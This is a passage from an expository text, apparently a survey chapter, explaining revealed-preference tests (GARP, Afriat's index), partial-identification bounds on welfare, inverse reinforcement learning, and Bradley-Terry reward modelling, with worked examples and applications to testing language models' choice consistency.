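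Now suppose that Friday's prices were 3 for apples and 1 for bread, and the shopper still bought (4, 1). She spent 13, although (3, 3) would have cost only 12. Her choices now reveal a strict preference for each basket over the other. The Afriat inequalities require the utility of (3, 3) to be higher than that of (4, 1) by at least Monday's multiplier and lower by at least Friday's, which is impossible because both multipliers are positive.

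GARP doesn't distinguish a slip of a few pennies from complete disorder. Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), measures how far the choices depart from GARP. We count a basket as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. As we lower e from 1, revealed preferences drop out, and the index is the value of e at which the last loop breaks. Friday's preference drops out when e falls below 12/13, and Monday's would drop out only below 5/6. Losing Friday's preference is enough to break the loop, so the index is 12/13, or about 0.92. Roughly speaking, her purchases fit some utility function if we allow her to waste up to about 8 percent of her budget. The shopper who bought apples, bread and cheese has an index of only 0.5.

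Among other indices, Varian's allows a different amount of waste for each purchase. The Houtman-Maks index counts the fewest purchases we would have to discard for the rest to satisfy GARP, which is one here. The Swaps index measures how much of the budget set the shopper would have preferred to what she bought. A least-squares index measures the distance from the observed data to the nearest data that satisfy GARP.

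Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, proved that no index of this kind can have two desirable properties at once, accuracy and continuity. An index is accurate if it gives a perfect score exactly when some continuous, increasing utility function fits the data, and it is continuous if tiny changes in the data never cause a jump in the score.

We can see why by varying Friday's apple price while bread costs 1. At a price of 1.99, (4, 1) costs 8.96 and (3, 3) costs 8.97, so the shopper could not afford (3, 3) and GARP holds. At 2, both baskets cost 9 and GARP fails. An accurate index must jump at 2, because it gives a perfect score at every price just below 2 and a worse one at 2. A continuous index must still give a perfect score at 2, even though no utility function fits the choices there. Afriat's index, Varian's index, the Swaps index and least squares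 all give that perfect score, while Houtman-Maks is accurate but jumps.

Chen, Lanier and Quah show that when any of the four continuous indices gives a perfect score, an arbitrarily small change to the purchased baskets would make the data rationalizable, so the inaccuracy is mild in this respect. But the inaccuracy also means that a best-fitting utility function may not exist. At an apple price of 2, one utility function fits if we allow 1 percent waste, another if we allow 0.1 percent, and so on, but none fits with no waste.

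### When passing the test means little

Suppose that on Friday both prices were still 1 and the shopper had 10 to spend, all of which she spent. Whatever she bought, she could have afforded Monday's basket on Friday but not Friday's basket on Monday. No loop is possible, so she would pass the test even if she chose at random. Two purchases can contradict each other only if their budget lines cross or at least touch, so that each basket can be affordable on the day she bought the other.

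Even when budgets cross, the test may be weak. A shopper who picks a random point on each budget line at the original prices violates GARP only if she buys less than half a kilo of bread on Monday and more than half a kilo on Friday. The first has a probability of about 8 percent and the second about 79 percent, so she satisfies GARP more than 93 percent of the time. The original shopper also satisfied GARP, but this is therefore very little evidence that she was maximising anything.

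Stephen Bronars suggested in 1987 measuring a test's power by how often such random choosers fail it. Adding budgets greatly increases that power. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP in a test with 25 budgets.

### How often people pass

In a particularly demanding portfolio-choice experiment by Ahn and colleagues (2014), each of 154 people chose from 50 budgets with three goods and varying prices. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, found in these data that only 20 people, or 13 percent, satisfied GARP across all 50 budgets. The mean efficiency index was 0.870. A single mistake can be enough to fail, so many people may have come fairly close despite the low pass rate.

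Scores are higher in simpler experiments. Chen, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 347 people from a representative US sample to different versions of a test with 25 two-good budgets. In the standard version, mean efficiency ranged from 0.963 to 0.985, depending on whether the choices concerned risk, time, food or sharing money. The earlier studies they survey report values from 0.81 to 0.99, averaging 0.918. These differences are hard to interpret because the number of goods and budgets affects how easily a loop can arise. Aguiar and Kashaev cite evidence from Nitsch and colleagues (2022) that the index is highly sensitive to the design of the test.

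The test also doesn't show why a shopper fails it. She may have made mistakes, her tastes may have changed, or she may share her loyalty card with a partner whose tastes differ from hers.

Utility maximisation can still help to predict the choices of people who violate it. Aguiar and Kashaev generated 50,000 artificial shoppers by drawing random baskets and keeping only those that didn't create a GARP violation. They trained Chronos-2, a general forecasting model from Amazon, on these histories, then used it to predict the choices of the 154 people. Its error was 31 percent lower for the next choice and 17 to 18 percent lower over longer horizons than that of the same model without this training. We can't tell from these figures alone how much of the gain came from the consistency of the artificial choices and how much came from training on any data with prices and budgets.

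### Reward models give an answer either way

RLHF usually has no counterpart to the GARP test. In the standard method, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), developers fit a Bradley-Terry model by choosing rewards that make the observed comparisons as likely as possible. This can produce rewards even if no ranking agrees with all the comparisons.

Suppose one person compares three responses many times, with equal numbers of trials for each pair. The person prefers A to B in 90 percent of trials, B to C in 90 percent, and C to A in 60 percent. No ranking matches all three majorities, but the fitted rewards are about 0.42 for A, 0 for B and −0.42 for C. They imply that the person would choose A over C 70 percent of the time, although the person usually chooses C. The rewards alone look like an ordinary ranking, so a developer would notice the discrepancy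 only by comparing the predictions with the data.

Even this check needs all three comparisons. If nobody had asked about A and C, rewards of 2.2, 0 and −2.2 would fit the other two frequencies perfectly. In general, when the comparisons contain no closed loop, some set of rewards will fit any answers, because we can give one response any reward and then choose each new reward to match the one comparison that links it to those already set. If a dataset has one pair of responses per prompt, each compared once, a rater who tossed a coin would pass every test of consistency. Asking raters to put several responses in order doesn't help, since a single ordering cannot place A above B, B above C and C above A.

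Budget choices test consistency much better than unconnected pairwise comparisons do. A shopper who buys one basket chooses it over every other basket she could afford, so her purchases have many chances to conflict. Twenty-five budgets were enough to detect nearly all random choosers, whereas 25 unconnected pairs would detect none. To test their raters, developers would need to plan comparisons that form loops, such as A with B, B with C, and A with C.

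When the comparisons form loops, the Bradley-Terry model requires more than a consistent ranking. If a person prefers A to B 90 percent of the time and B to C 90 percent of the time, the log-odds must add, so the person must prefer A to C almost 99 percent of the time. Someone who does so only 80 percent of the time has a consistent ranking but violates the model. Rawat therefore describes Bradley-Terry consistency as strictly stronger than GARP.

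### A proposal to train models on consistency

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) argues that developers should apply theorems like Afriat's to the choices of language models. A developer would generate budget problems, ask the model to choose, and calculate 1 minus the efficiency index, which is 1/13 for the shopper with the loop. The developer could report this number as a test result or add it to the training objective as a penalty. The test needs no labelled answers, because it only compares the model's choices with each other. Since GARP is necessary and sufficient for some utility function to fit the choices, a model that satisfies it would also pass any other test of utility maximisation on the same data.

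The proposal also covers probabilities. If a model assigns a 60 percent chance to rain and a 60 percent chance to no rain, a bettor can stake half a unit against each and gain 0.1 whatever the weather. Andrews would use the size of this guaranteed gain as a penalty. A third test, based on a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can together explain a series of portfolio choices.

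Andrews suggests keeping the model's role fixed within each batch of problems, since there is no obvious reason for a model playing a retiree to choose like one playing a student. Contradictory choices on two wordings of the same problem count as a violation. The efficiency index can be perfect even when GARP fails, as with the apple price of exactly 2. Andrews proves that this has probability zero if the prices are drawn independently from continuous distributions and each choice uses up its budget and depends only on that problem's prices and income.

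So far, no experiments have tested this proposal. Aguiar and Kashaev object that the penalty might interfere with training in unexpected ways, that someone has to choose its weight, and that the efficiency index may be too unreliable to serve as a target. They prefer to put consistency into the training data, as they did with the artificial shoppers.

Andrews also emphasises that consistency is not enough for good behaviour. A model that always spends half its budget on each of two goods has a penalty of zero, because its choices maximise the product of the quantities. This is true whether the goods are apples and bread or medicine and fireworks. The penalty favours choices that fit some utility function, whichever one it is, so developers would still need another source of information about which one the model should maximise.

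### GARP tests of language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues ran the first such test in 2023, on GPT-3.5. In each run, the model divided 100 points between two goods in 25 problems with different prices. For each of the four kinds of choice, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs satisfied GARP. Mean efficiency was at least 0.997, higher than for the people who took the same test.

The wording of the prices mattered a great deal. Changing "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", with the same budgets, lowered the model's mean efficiency to between 0.70 and 0.90. Requiring the model to pick from 11 listed options lowered it to between 0.78 and 0.91. People's scores also fell, but by less.

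The estimated preferences give another reason for caution. In all four domains, GPT-3.5 gave the two goods almost equal weight, with nearly the same curvature. Dividing the points in proportion to the exchange rates would produce very similar estimates. If a point buys two units of one good or one unit of the other, the first good would get two-thirds of the points. A model could follow this rule and satisfy GARP perfectly without any view about meat and tomatoes or about its own payment and someone else's. The human estimates differed much more between domains, with a weight of 0.74 on one's own payment and 0.58 on meat.

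In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four newer models. Mean efficiency ranged from 0.953 to 1.000. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed near 1 when the researchers put all 25 problems in one prompt or offered multiple-choice answers, but two much smaller models did not. With all the problems in one prompt, Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0.756 in the sharing task and Qwen2.5-7B to 0.739 in the risk task. GPT-3.5's sensitivity to format may therefore have been a weakness of less capable models, though this study did not repeat the change in price wording.

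The evidence on whether assigned personas affect a model's consistency is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that personas such as an occupation or an age group had no significant effect on efficiency, whereas Wen (2025), according to Andrews, found that expert personas substantially reduced GARP compliance. In separate games about bargaining, sharing and risk, Wang and colleagues found that personas significantly changed the models' choices in 36 percent of comparisons. A model may therefore choose consistently within one conversation and still act on different preferences in the next. Rawat recommends treating GARP tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

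Two-good tests are also relatively easy to pass, because they cannot contain a case like the apples, bread and cheese, where every pair of purchases is consistent but the full chain is not. Andrews expects GARP to be harder for language models to satisfy when tests include more goods and more budgets, which are easy to generate. Some newer training methods drop the Bradley-Terry assumption and allow for cyclic preferences, but as of March 2026 Rawat knew of no study that had run GARP tests on the resulting models.

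## Few choices: putting bounds on preferences and welfare

The utility functions that fit a shopper's purchases can rank baskets she never bought differently, but they also have many rankings in common. Hal Varian's 1982 work on GARP included a method for finding these common rankings, a task economists call recoverability. For any basket, the method finds which others must be better, which must be worse, and which can't be ranked against it from the purchases alone.

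### Better, worse and undecided baskets

The shopper bought (3, 3) on Monday, when apples and bread both cost 1, and (4, 1) on Friday, when bread cost 3. We assume she always prefers more food to less, and we want to compare (3, 3) with other baskets of a kilos of apples and b kilos of bread.

Any basket with a + b ≤ 6 is no better than (3, 3), because she could have bought it on Monday. Any basket with a + 3b ≤ 7 is worse than (3, 3), because she could have bought it on Friday, so it is no better than (4, 1), which is itself worse than (3, 3). For example, 7 kilos of apples would have cost more than she spent on Monday, but we still know she likes them less than (3, 3). A basket with more of one food than (3, 3) and no less of the other is better.

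Her purchases don't determine how she ranks anything else. The basket (6, 1) would have cost 7 on Monday and 9 on Friday, more than she spent on either day, and it has more apples than (3, 3) but less bread. This is why the two utility functions we built from her purchases could rank it differently.

The indifference curve through (3, 3) must pass through the undecided region, so the edges of the other two regions bound it. Crawford and De Rock acknowledge that these bounds can be far apart when there are few purchases, which is why some critics think the approach is uninformative. The bounds converge to a single curve as the observed prices and budgets approach covering every possibility.

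The same reasoning limits what she might buy next. Suppose that on Sunday bread costs 2, apples still cost 1, and she spends 9. Her budget allows up to 4.5 kilos of bread. But she can afford (3, 3), so whatever she buys must be at least as good, and GARP then requires that it cost at least 6 at Monday's prices. If she buys b kilos of bread, she has 9 − 2b left for apples, and the basket costs 9 − b at Monday's prices. She will therefore buy at most 3 kilos of bread.

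### How much money makes up for a price rise?

At Friday's prices, the basket (3, 3) would cost 3 + 9 = 12, so 12 is enough to make the shopper as well off as she was with that basket. She may need less if she is happy to replace some of the bread with apples.

Monday's purchase gives a lower limit of 6. No food was cheaper on Friday than on Monday, so anything she could buy for less than 6 on Friday would also have cost less than 6 on Monday, and she likes (3, 3) better. With exactly 6 on Friday, she could buy 6 kilos of apples, which would also have cost 6 on Monday, and she might like them as much as (3, 3). Monday's purchase alone puts the answer between 6 and 12.

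Friday's purchase raises the lower limit to 7. She spent 7 and chose (4, 1), so no basket that costs 7 or less at those prices is better for her than (4, 1). Since she strictly prefers (3, 3) to (4, 1), she needs more than 7 to be as well off as she would be with (3, 3), and the range is now 7 to 12.

This range cannot be narrowed without further information. Under the utility function min{a + b − 5, a + 3b − 7}, which fits both purchases, she needs 8. Under min{a + b − 1, a + 3b − 7}, which also fits both, she needs 12. Other solutions to the Afriat inequalities give every amount between 8 and 12, and amounts as close to 7 as we like.

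Economists call the ratio of this amount to her original spending a true cost-of-living index. She spent 6 on Monday, so her cost of living has risen by between 17 and 100 percent. An office that only repriced Monday's basket would report 100 percent.

A third purchase can lower the upper limit. If she buys (5, 2) on Sunday when she could have afforded (3, 3), then (5, 2) is at least as good for her as (3, 3). It costs 11 at Friday's prices, so the upper limit falls from 12 to 11.

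### What each assumption buys

The economist Charles Manski has argued since the late 1980s that researchers should report ranges like these. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, recommends starting with assumptions weak enough that nearly everyone would accept them, and seeing what they imply together with the data. The researcher then adds stronger assumptions and reports how much each one narrows the answer. For the shopper's first two purchases, this could look as follows, with each row keeping the assumptions above it:

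| What we use | Money she needs at Friday's prices |
|---|---|
| More food is better, and Monday's purchase was her best choice | 6 to 12 |
| Friday's purchase came from the same preferences | 7 to 12 |
| A doubled budget would double every purchase | 8.4 to 12 |
| Utility is aʳ + bʳ for some number r | 9.99 |

The third row implies that with 8.4 to spend at Friday's prices she would buy (4.8, 1.2), which has the same proportions as (4, 1). That basket would have cost 6 on Monday, so it is no better than (3, 3), and she needs at least 8.4 to be as well off as with (3, 3). In the last row, equal purchases at equal prices fit any r below 1, but she also bought four times as much of one food when it cost a third as much as the other, which fits only an r of about 0.21 and so leaves a single answer.

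The formula in the last row fits both purchases perfectly, but it would have fitted many other pairs of purchases too, and we have no particular reason to believe it. Stronger assumptions can give a narrower but less credible answer, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. People who disagree about the formula might still agree on the range 7 to 12.

Manski also gives a medical example. Suppose we want to know what share of patients would survive if they all received a certain treatment. A clinician gave it to 70 percent of patients, and 40 percent of all patients both received it and survived. We don't know how many of the other 30 percent would have survived with it. If none would have, the share is 40 percent, and if all would have, it is 70 percent. The records of two other clinicians give ranges of 20 to 60 percent and 50 to 100 percent. If we assume that the three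 groups of patients have the same chance of surviving with the treatment, the share must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50 and 60 percent.

Researchers more often assume that patients who did not get the treatment would have done as well with it as those who did. This gives an exact figure for each clinician: 57, 33 and 100 percent. These figures contradict the assumption that the three groups are alike, so at least one of the two assumptions is false. Someone who looked at only one clinician's figure would not see the conflict.

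Many researchers dislike ranges. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of missing survey answers in 1954, but later played it down because the resulting values were too large to be useful. Manski responds that a wide range correctly describes weak evidence, and that incentives push researchers towards stronger claims than they can defend.

A more principled defence of single answers is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. Manski notes that it has also been popular in AI. Blumer and colleagues, for example, wrote in 1987 that machine learning often aims to find the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Manski accepts that simplicity can matter for computation, but knows of no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. This seems right for the shopper, since the convenience of the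 formula aʳ + bʳ is not evidence of how much she likes bread.

### Household budgets and a survey about streams

In real spending data, budgets often rise faster than prices, so the budget lines rarely cross and the purchases reveal little about preferences. In *Nonparametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference*, Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2003) dealt with this by estimating Engel curves, which describe how purchases change with the total budget at fixed prices. They could then estimate what households would have bought at a given year's prices with any budget, and choose the budgets that gave the most informative comparisons.

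In the shopper's example, an Engel curve could replace the assumption about doubling. If the curve showed that she would buy (4.8, 1.2) with 8.4 to spend at Friday's prices, we would get the same lower limit of 8.4 from evidence about her spending.

Blundell and colleagues applied the method to Britain's Family Expenditure Survey and obtained tight bounds on the true cost of living for periods in which the estimated purchases were consistent with revealed preference. In *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses* (2008), the same three economists derived the tightest possible bounds on how consumers at different income levels would respond to price changes. The method does not specify a formula for utility, but it does make a substantial assumption. Because the survey samples different households each year, the method treats the average purchases of households with a given budget as if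 one consumer had made them.

In *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, Banzhaf (2026) put bounds on each household's preferences separately. The paper uses a survey from 2009 and 2010 in which 1,512 residents of the southern Appalachian Mountains each answered six questions about a programme to repair acid rain damage to the region's streams, forests and bird populations. Each question offered a choice between no programme and one or two versions of it, each with stated improvements and a yearly tax.

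Banzhaf assumed that people prefer more money and healthier ecosystems, that their preferences are continuous, and that a mix of two options is never worse than both of them. He used these assumptions to value a programme that would improve 15,000 streams and 250,000 acres of forest and partly restore the bird populations. The average household's value was between $44 and $210 a year. A mixed logit model, which assumes particular probability distributions for people's tastes and for random errors, gave $49.

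The mixed logit estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval of $35 to $64, which reflects sampling error but not doubt about the model. Sampling error was also small for Banzhaf's bounds, at a few dollars for the lower bound and about $11 either way for the upper bound. Surveying more households would reduce this error, but to close the gap between the bounds, he would need to ask each household more questions.

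These figures leave out any general preference for acting or for leaving things alone. When Banzhaf included it, the range became −$282 to $223, so the weak assumptions were not enough to show whether the average household would want the programme. Assuming that each household's utility was linear narrowed the range to between −$130 and $190. When he also assumed that every household had the same tastes, he got a single figure of $40. A simple logit model gave $21 and the mixed logit gave $77. These three figures differ by a factor of almost four, and all lie within both ranges.

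Banzhaf's bounds depend on how he treated errors. About 12 percent of households gave answers that no utility function of the assumed kind could fit. If he had allowed errors of any size, every utility function would have fit and there would have been no bounds. He therefore chose the functions that needed the smallest errors, which averaged less than $1, compared with about $75 in the mixed logit. This is reasonable, but like Occam's razor, it is a preference for one kind of explanation over others.

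### What more choices can deliver

*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that identification does not guarantee that an estimate of a person's utility will approach the truth as they make more choices. Suppose a person's true utilities u for A, B and C are 0, 6 and 10, and after k choices an analyst reports 100 + u/k. After 10 choices, the report is 100, 100.6 and 101. After 1,000 choices, it is 100, 100.006 and 100.01. Every report is a positive affine transformation of u, so it predicts all choices between gambles correctly. But as k grows, the reports approach 100 for all three options, which would mean the person is indifferent between them.

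The analyst can prevent this by fixing the utility of the worst and best outcomes. When the outcomes are amounts of money, everyone agrees that the smallest is worst and the largest is best, so the analyst can set their utilities to 0 and 1. Chambers and colleagues prove that with this scale, the estimated utility approaches the true one whenever the estimated preferences approach the true ones, for a broad class of models of choice under uncertainty that includes expected utility.

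They also show that an experimenter can design a sequence of questions, each about two options, so that any continuous preferences that fit all the answers so far converge to the true ones as the answers accumulate. The proof requires that both the true and the estimated preferences always favour more money, which limits how much an estimate can vary between the options the person has compared.

The result still holds if the person makes mistakes, as long as they are always more likely to choose the better option than the worse one, by at least some fixed margin. Chambers and colleagues measure the utility of a basket of goods by finding an equally good basket that contains the same amount of every good, and using that amount as the utility. On this scale (3, 3) has a utility of 3. The utility of (4, 1) is between 1.75 and 3, because the shopper bought it on Friday when she could have bought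 (1.75, 1.75), and she preferred (3, 3) to it on Monday.

An analyst who picks the utility function that agrees with the most choices will approach the true one, but perhaps slowly. In one of the two settings studied, halving the guaranteed maximum error takes 16 times as many choices with two goods and 64 times as many with three. The actual error may be much smaller than the guaranteed maximum.

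A few choices can still be useful when we only need to predict similar ones. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared two ways of telling an AI agent what a person wants. They asked 267 people to choose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then to write instructions for an agent that would choose for them. One copy of the agent, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5, received the person's 13 choices, and another received the instructions. Each copy then predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs.

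The copy with the choices was right 74 percent of the time, the copy with the instructions 71 percent, and the model with no information about the person 65 percent. Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal violations of expected utility. Two choices from easy pairs raised accuracy to only 68 percent.

In each easy pair, one lottery was clearly better, so people with very different attitudes to risk would choose the same one. These choices rule out few utility functions. If a shopper's budgets never cross, the purchases are uninformative for the same reason.

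The comparison partly reflects people's difficulty in describing their preferences. When the model wrote instructions from a person's 13 choices, accuracy was 73 percent, about the same as with the choices themselves. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom one copy was more accurate, 56 percent delegated their decisions to it, not significantly more than chance.

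Before seeing any of a person's choices, the AI agent could predict about two-thirds of them correctly from how people usually choose. Even 13 of the person's choices raised its accuracy by only 9 percentage points, so the experiment does not suggest that two choices nearly identify a person's utility. A standard economic model with one parameter for risk aversion, fitted to the same choices, did as well as the AI agent.

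### Rewards that make a demonstration optimal

In IRL, an expert's demonstrations take the place of purchases. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards make an observed policy optimal. In every state, the expert's action must return at least as much as taking any other action once and then following the expert's policy. When we know the policy and the environment, each return is a sum of rewards with known weights, so these conditions are linear inequalities. The rewards that satisfy all of them form the feasible set.

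Recall the worker who steers a cart to dock A when it could also go to dock B or wait. Reaching a dock ends the run. Suppose that we don't know the reward for waiting either, and call the three rewards r_A, r_B and r_W. With a discount rate of 0.9, going straight to A is optimal if

- r_B ≤ r_A, so that going to B is no better, and
- r_W + 0.9 r_A ≤ r_A, or r_W ≤ 0.1 r_A, so that waiting a step before going to A is no better.

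The feasible set includes the two reward functions from earlier, with 10 for A, 0 for waiting and either 5 or −5 for B. It also includes −10 for A, −20 for B and −2 for waiting. Under these rewards the worker dislikes dock A, but B is worse, and waiting forever would give a total reward of −20.

Setting all three rewards to zero also satisfies both conditions. Every policy is optimal under the zero reward, so that reward fits any demonstration in any environment. For the same reason, Afriat's theorem excludes utility functions that give every basket the same number.

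Skalse and colleagues exclude the zero reward by assuming more about the expert, namely that whenever several actions are optimal, the expert sometimes takes each of them. An action that the expert never takes must then be strictly worse. In the cart example, both inequalities become strict and the zero reward no longer fits. (It would still fit an expert who sometimes took every action in every state.)

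They prove that the policy of such an expert determines the reward up to what they call optimality-preserving transformations. To construct one, we choose any number Ψ(s) for each state s, which will be the new value of being in that state. The new reward R₂ must satisfy

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, where S′ is the next state and E is the average over where the action might lead. The two sides must be equal for the actions that were optimal under the old reward, and only for those. We can therefore think of the construction as setting the average reward of each optimal action so that the two sides match, and giving every other action any lower average reward.

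For the cart, the value after reaching a dock is 0. If we choose a starting value of 10, then r_A must be 10, r_B can be any number below 10, and r_W can be any number below 1. If we choose −10, then r_A must be −10, r_B can be any number below −10, and r_W can be any number below −1. In general, we can choose one number freely for each state where the expert still has a choice, and another, limited only from above, for each action the expert avoids.

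Any of these rewards can be used to compute an optimal policy in the expert's environment. In a new environment, the choice of reward can matter a great deal, even if the expert visited every state. Suppose a road leads to a dock 90 percent of the time and into a ditch 10 percent of the time. Rewards of 10 for the dock and −40 for the ditch average 5, and so does a reward of 5 for either outcome, so demonstrations cannot distinguish them. If ice raises the chance of the ditch to 50 percent, the first pair averages −15 and the second still averages 5.

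Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that can depend on the next state, as in this example. For actions whose transition probabilities change, we can pick any average rewards and find a reward function that gives those averages under the new probabilities and fits the original data equally well.

### Reporting one reward or the whole set

IRL methods usually report a single reward function. Ng and Russell suggested choosing one that maximises the margin by which the expert's actions beat the alternatives, while limiting the size of the rewards and preferring small ones. If we limit the cart's rewards to between −10 and 10, the widest margin requires 10 for A, −10 for waiting and −1 or less for B. The worker's behaviour is equally compatible with 5 for B and 0 for waiting. The negative numbers come from the selection rule, but a reader who saw only the final reward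 function could easily think the worker's behaviour had revealed them.

Skalse and colleagues, who cite Manski as a model, instead keep the assumptions fixed and describe everything that remains possible.

Other researchers have studied how to estimate the feasible set from limited data, how many samples this takes, and how to do it when several agents interact. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) explicitly describes the set for an optimal expert and for two kinds of expert who choose at random but favour better actions. For the optimal expert, each reward in the set corresponds to a freely chosen value for each state and a penalty of zero or more for each action, much as in the cart example.

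Demonstrations by imperfect workers can make the set smaller. Suppose we fix r_A at 10, and a second worker waits one step before going to A. If we know that this worker loses at most 2 compared with the best policy, then r_W + 9 ≥ 8, so r_W is at least −1. The optimal worker's behaviour gave us only an upper limit of 1. If a third worker goes to B and loses at most 6, then r_B is at least 4, which rules out the candidate with −5 for B.

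*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends this idea to cases in which nobody behaves optimally. Each demonstrator's behavior is consistent with a set of possible rewards, and the method keeps the rewards that belong to every set, just as Manski combined the ranges from three clinicians. The method needs credible limits on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal behavior. These limits do not exclude the zero reward, under which nobody falls short, so the method also needs some other way to fix the scale of the reward.

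A set of rewards is less convenient than a single reward, because a training algorithm needs one objective and someone has to decide how to act when rewards in the set rank actions differently. But a developer can use the set to see what to ask about next. For example, a developer who has watched only the first worker has no lower limit on r_B, so r_B is something to ask about.

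## Noisy comparisons: how an assumption about error supplies a scale

Mistakes can be evidence about utility, although an analyst who picks the utility function that agrees with the most choices treats them as something to average out. If a person usually picks A over B but sometimes picks B, the share of lapses may show how close the two options are in utility. Psychologists and economists have long used this idea to get a utility scale without gambles, and developers of language models rely on it when they train on comparisons.

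### From Thurstone to reward models

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an option makes a slightly different impression each time a person considers it. He assumed that the impressions follow a normal distribution and that the person picks whichever option makes the stronger impression at the time. R. Duncan Luce started from the choice probabilities instead. In his 1959 model, each option has a positive strength, and the person picks it with a probability proportional to that strength. If A has a strength of 2.7 and B has 1, the person chooses A over B with probability 2.7/3.7, or 73 percent. Adding a third option with a strength of 0.37 lowers A's share to 66 percent, but the odds of A against B stay at 2.7 to 1.

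The economist Daniel McFadden connected Luce's formula with utility maximisation in the early 1970s. In a random utility model, the person picks the option with the highest u + ε, where u is the utility that the researcher wants to estimate and ε is an error that varies between options and occasions. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution. The probability that A beats B is then

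P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)).

This is the logit formula from the breakfast example, and u is the logarithm of Luce's strength.

For comparisons of two options, the logit model is also the Bradley-Terry model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that developers apply it by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, then adjusting the network until differences between its outputs predict which responses people preferred. Rawat points out that this is the standard way to estimate a logit model.

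Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain the source of the errors in the usual interpretation. In this interpretation, each annotator adds a personal bias to the true value of each response and always picks the response with the higher total. The choices look random only because we don't know which annotator will answer, so the "errors" include disagreement between annotators.

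### Why a judge who errs can reveal more

In the earlier example, a safe action is worth 0 and a risky one is equally likely to end in a win or a loss. If a loss is worth −1, the risky action is better when a win is worth 1.1 but not when it is worth 0.9. A judge who compares the outcomes without error gives the same answers in both cases.

Now suppose her errors follow the logit formula. She picks the safe result over a loss 73 percent of the time. She picks a win over the safe result 71 percent of the time if the win is worth 0.9 and 75 percent if it is worth 1.1. With enough comparisons, we can work out which action is better.

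Skalse and colleagues assume that the log-odds of preferring one fragment of behaviour to another equal the difference in their returns multiplied by a known number β. They prove that if the judge compares every possible pair of fragments, including the empty one, the frequencies of the judge's choices determine the reward of every step that can occur. With β = 1, for example, if the judge prefers a single step to the empty fragment 73 percent of the time, the step's reward is about 1.

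If she compares only complete runs, reward can still be shifted earlier or later in a run without changing the frequencies, just as it can without changing choices between lotteries. Lottery choices also leave the unit of reward undetermined, but here the known β fixes it.

Skalse and colleagues stress that these results depend heavily on the exact form of the errors and on having unlimited data. Strong preferences require the most data because the judge rarely errs. At a gap of 10, the judge errs about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at a gap of 11, about once in 60,000. Developers usually compare each pair of responses only once, so most of what they learn about the size of a gap comes from the network giving similar responses similar scores.

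Even a perfectly measured scale may be the wrong one for averaging wins and losses. The calculation for the risky action assumes that the scale governing the judge's errors is also right for that purpose. But people may make few errors simply because a difference is easy to see, even if it matters little, as with Whitfill and Slocum's spelling mistake.

### The same choices on two scales

Suppose A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time. Under the logit model, each utility gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. The gap between A and C is therefore about 2.0, and A should beat C 88.0 percent of the time. If the difference between errors instead follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each gap is 0.61, and A should beat C 89.0 percent of the time.

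We could tell these predictions apart with unlimited data, but we barely can with real data sets. Even if we knew the first two shares exactly, we would need about 4,000 comparisons of A with C before the one-point difference was twice its standard error.

The difference between 1.0 and 0.61 is partly just a choice of unit. We can remove it by measuring every gap in multiples of the 73 percent gap:

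| How often the better option wins | Gap with logistic errors | Gap with normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

The two models nearly agree about moderate preferences and disagree about strong ones, where lapses are too rare to measure well.

Other assumptions are easier to reject. If the win rate rose linearly with the gap, A would beat C 96 percent of the time. The rule that turns gaps into win rates is called the link function, and assuming the wrong one can do practical harm. In the *Sign-SZPO* (2025) experiments, most of the algorithms that assumed a logistic link performed significantly worse when the true link was linear.

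When no set of rewards fits the choice frequencies, the fitted rewards also depend on how often people compared each pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that standard training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predictions are closest to the true frequencies, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. For the earlier example of a person who prefers A to B and B to C 90 percent of the time, but C to A 60 percent of the time, the fitted reward gap between A and B was 0.42 with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. If the developer had compared A with C only a tenth as often as the other pairs, the gap would have been 1.68. The person's preferences are the same in both cases, and more data with the same mix of pairs would not change either number.

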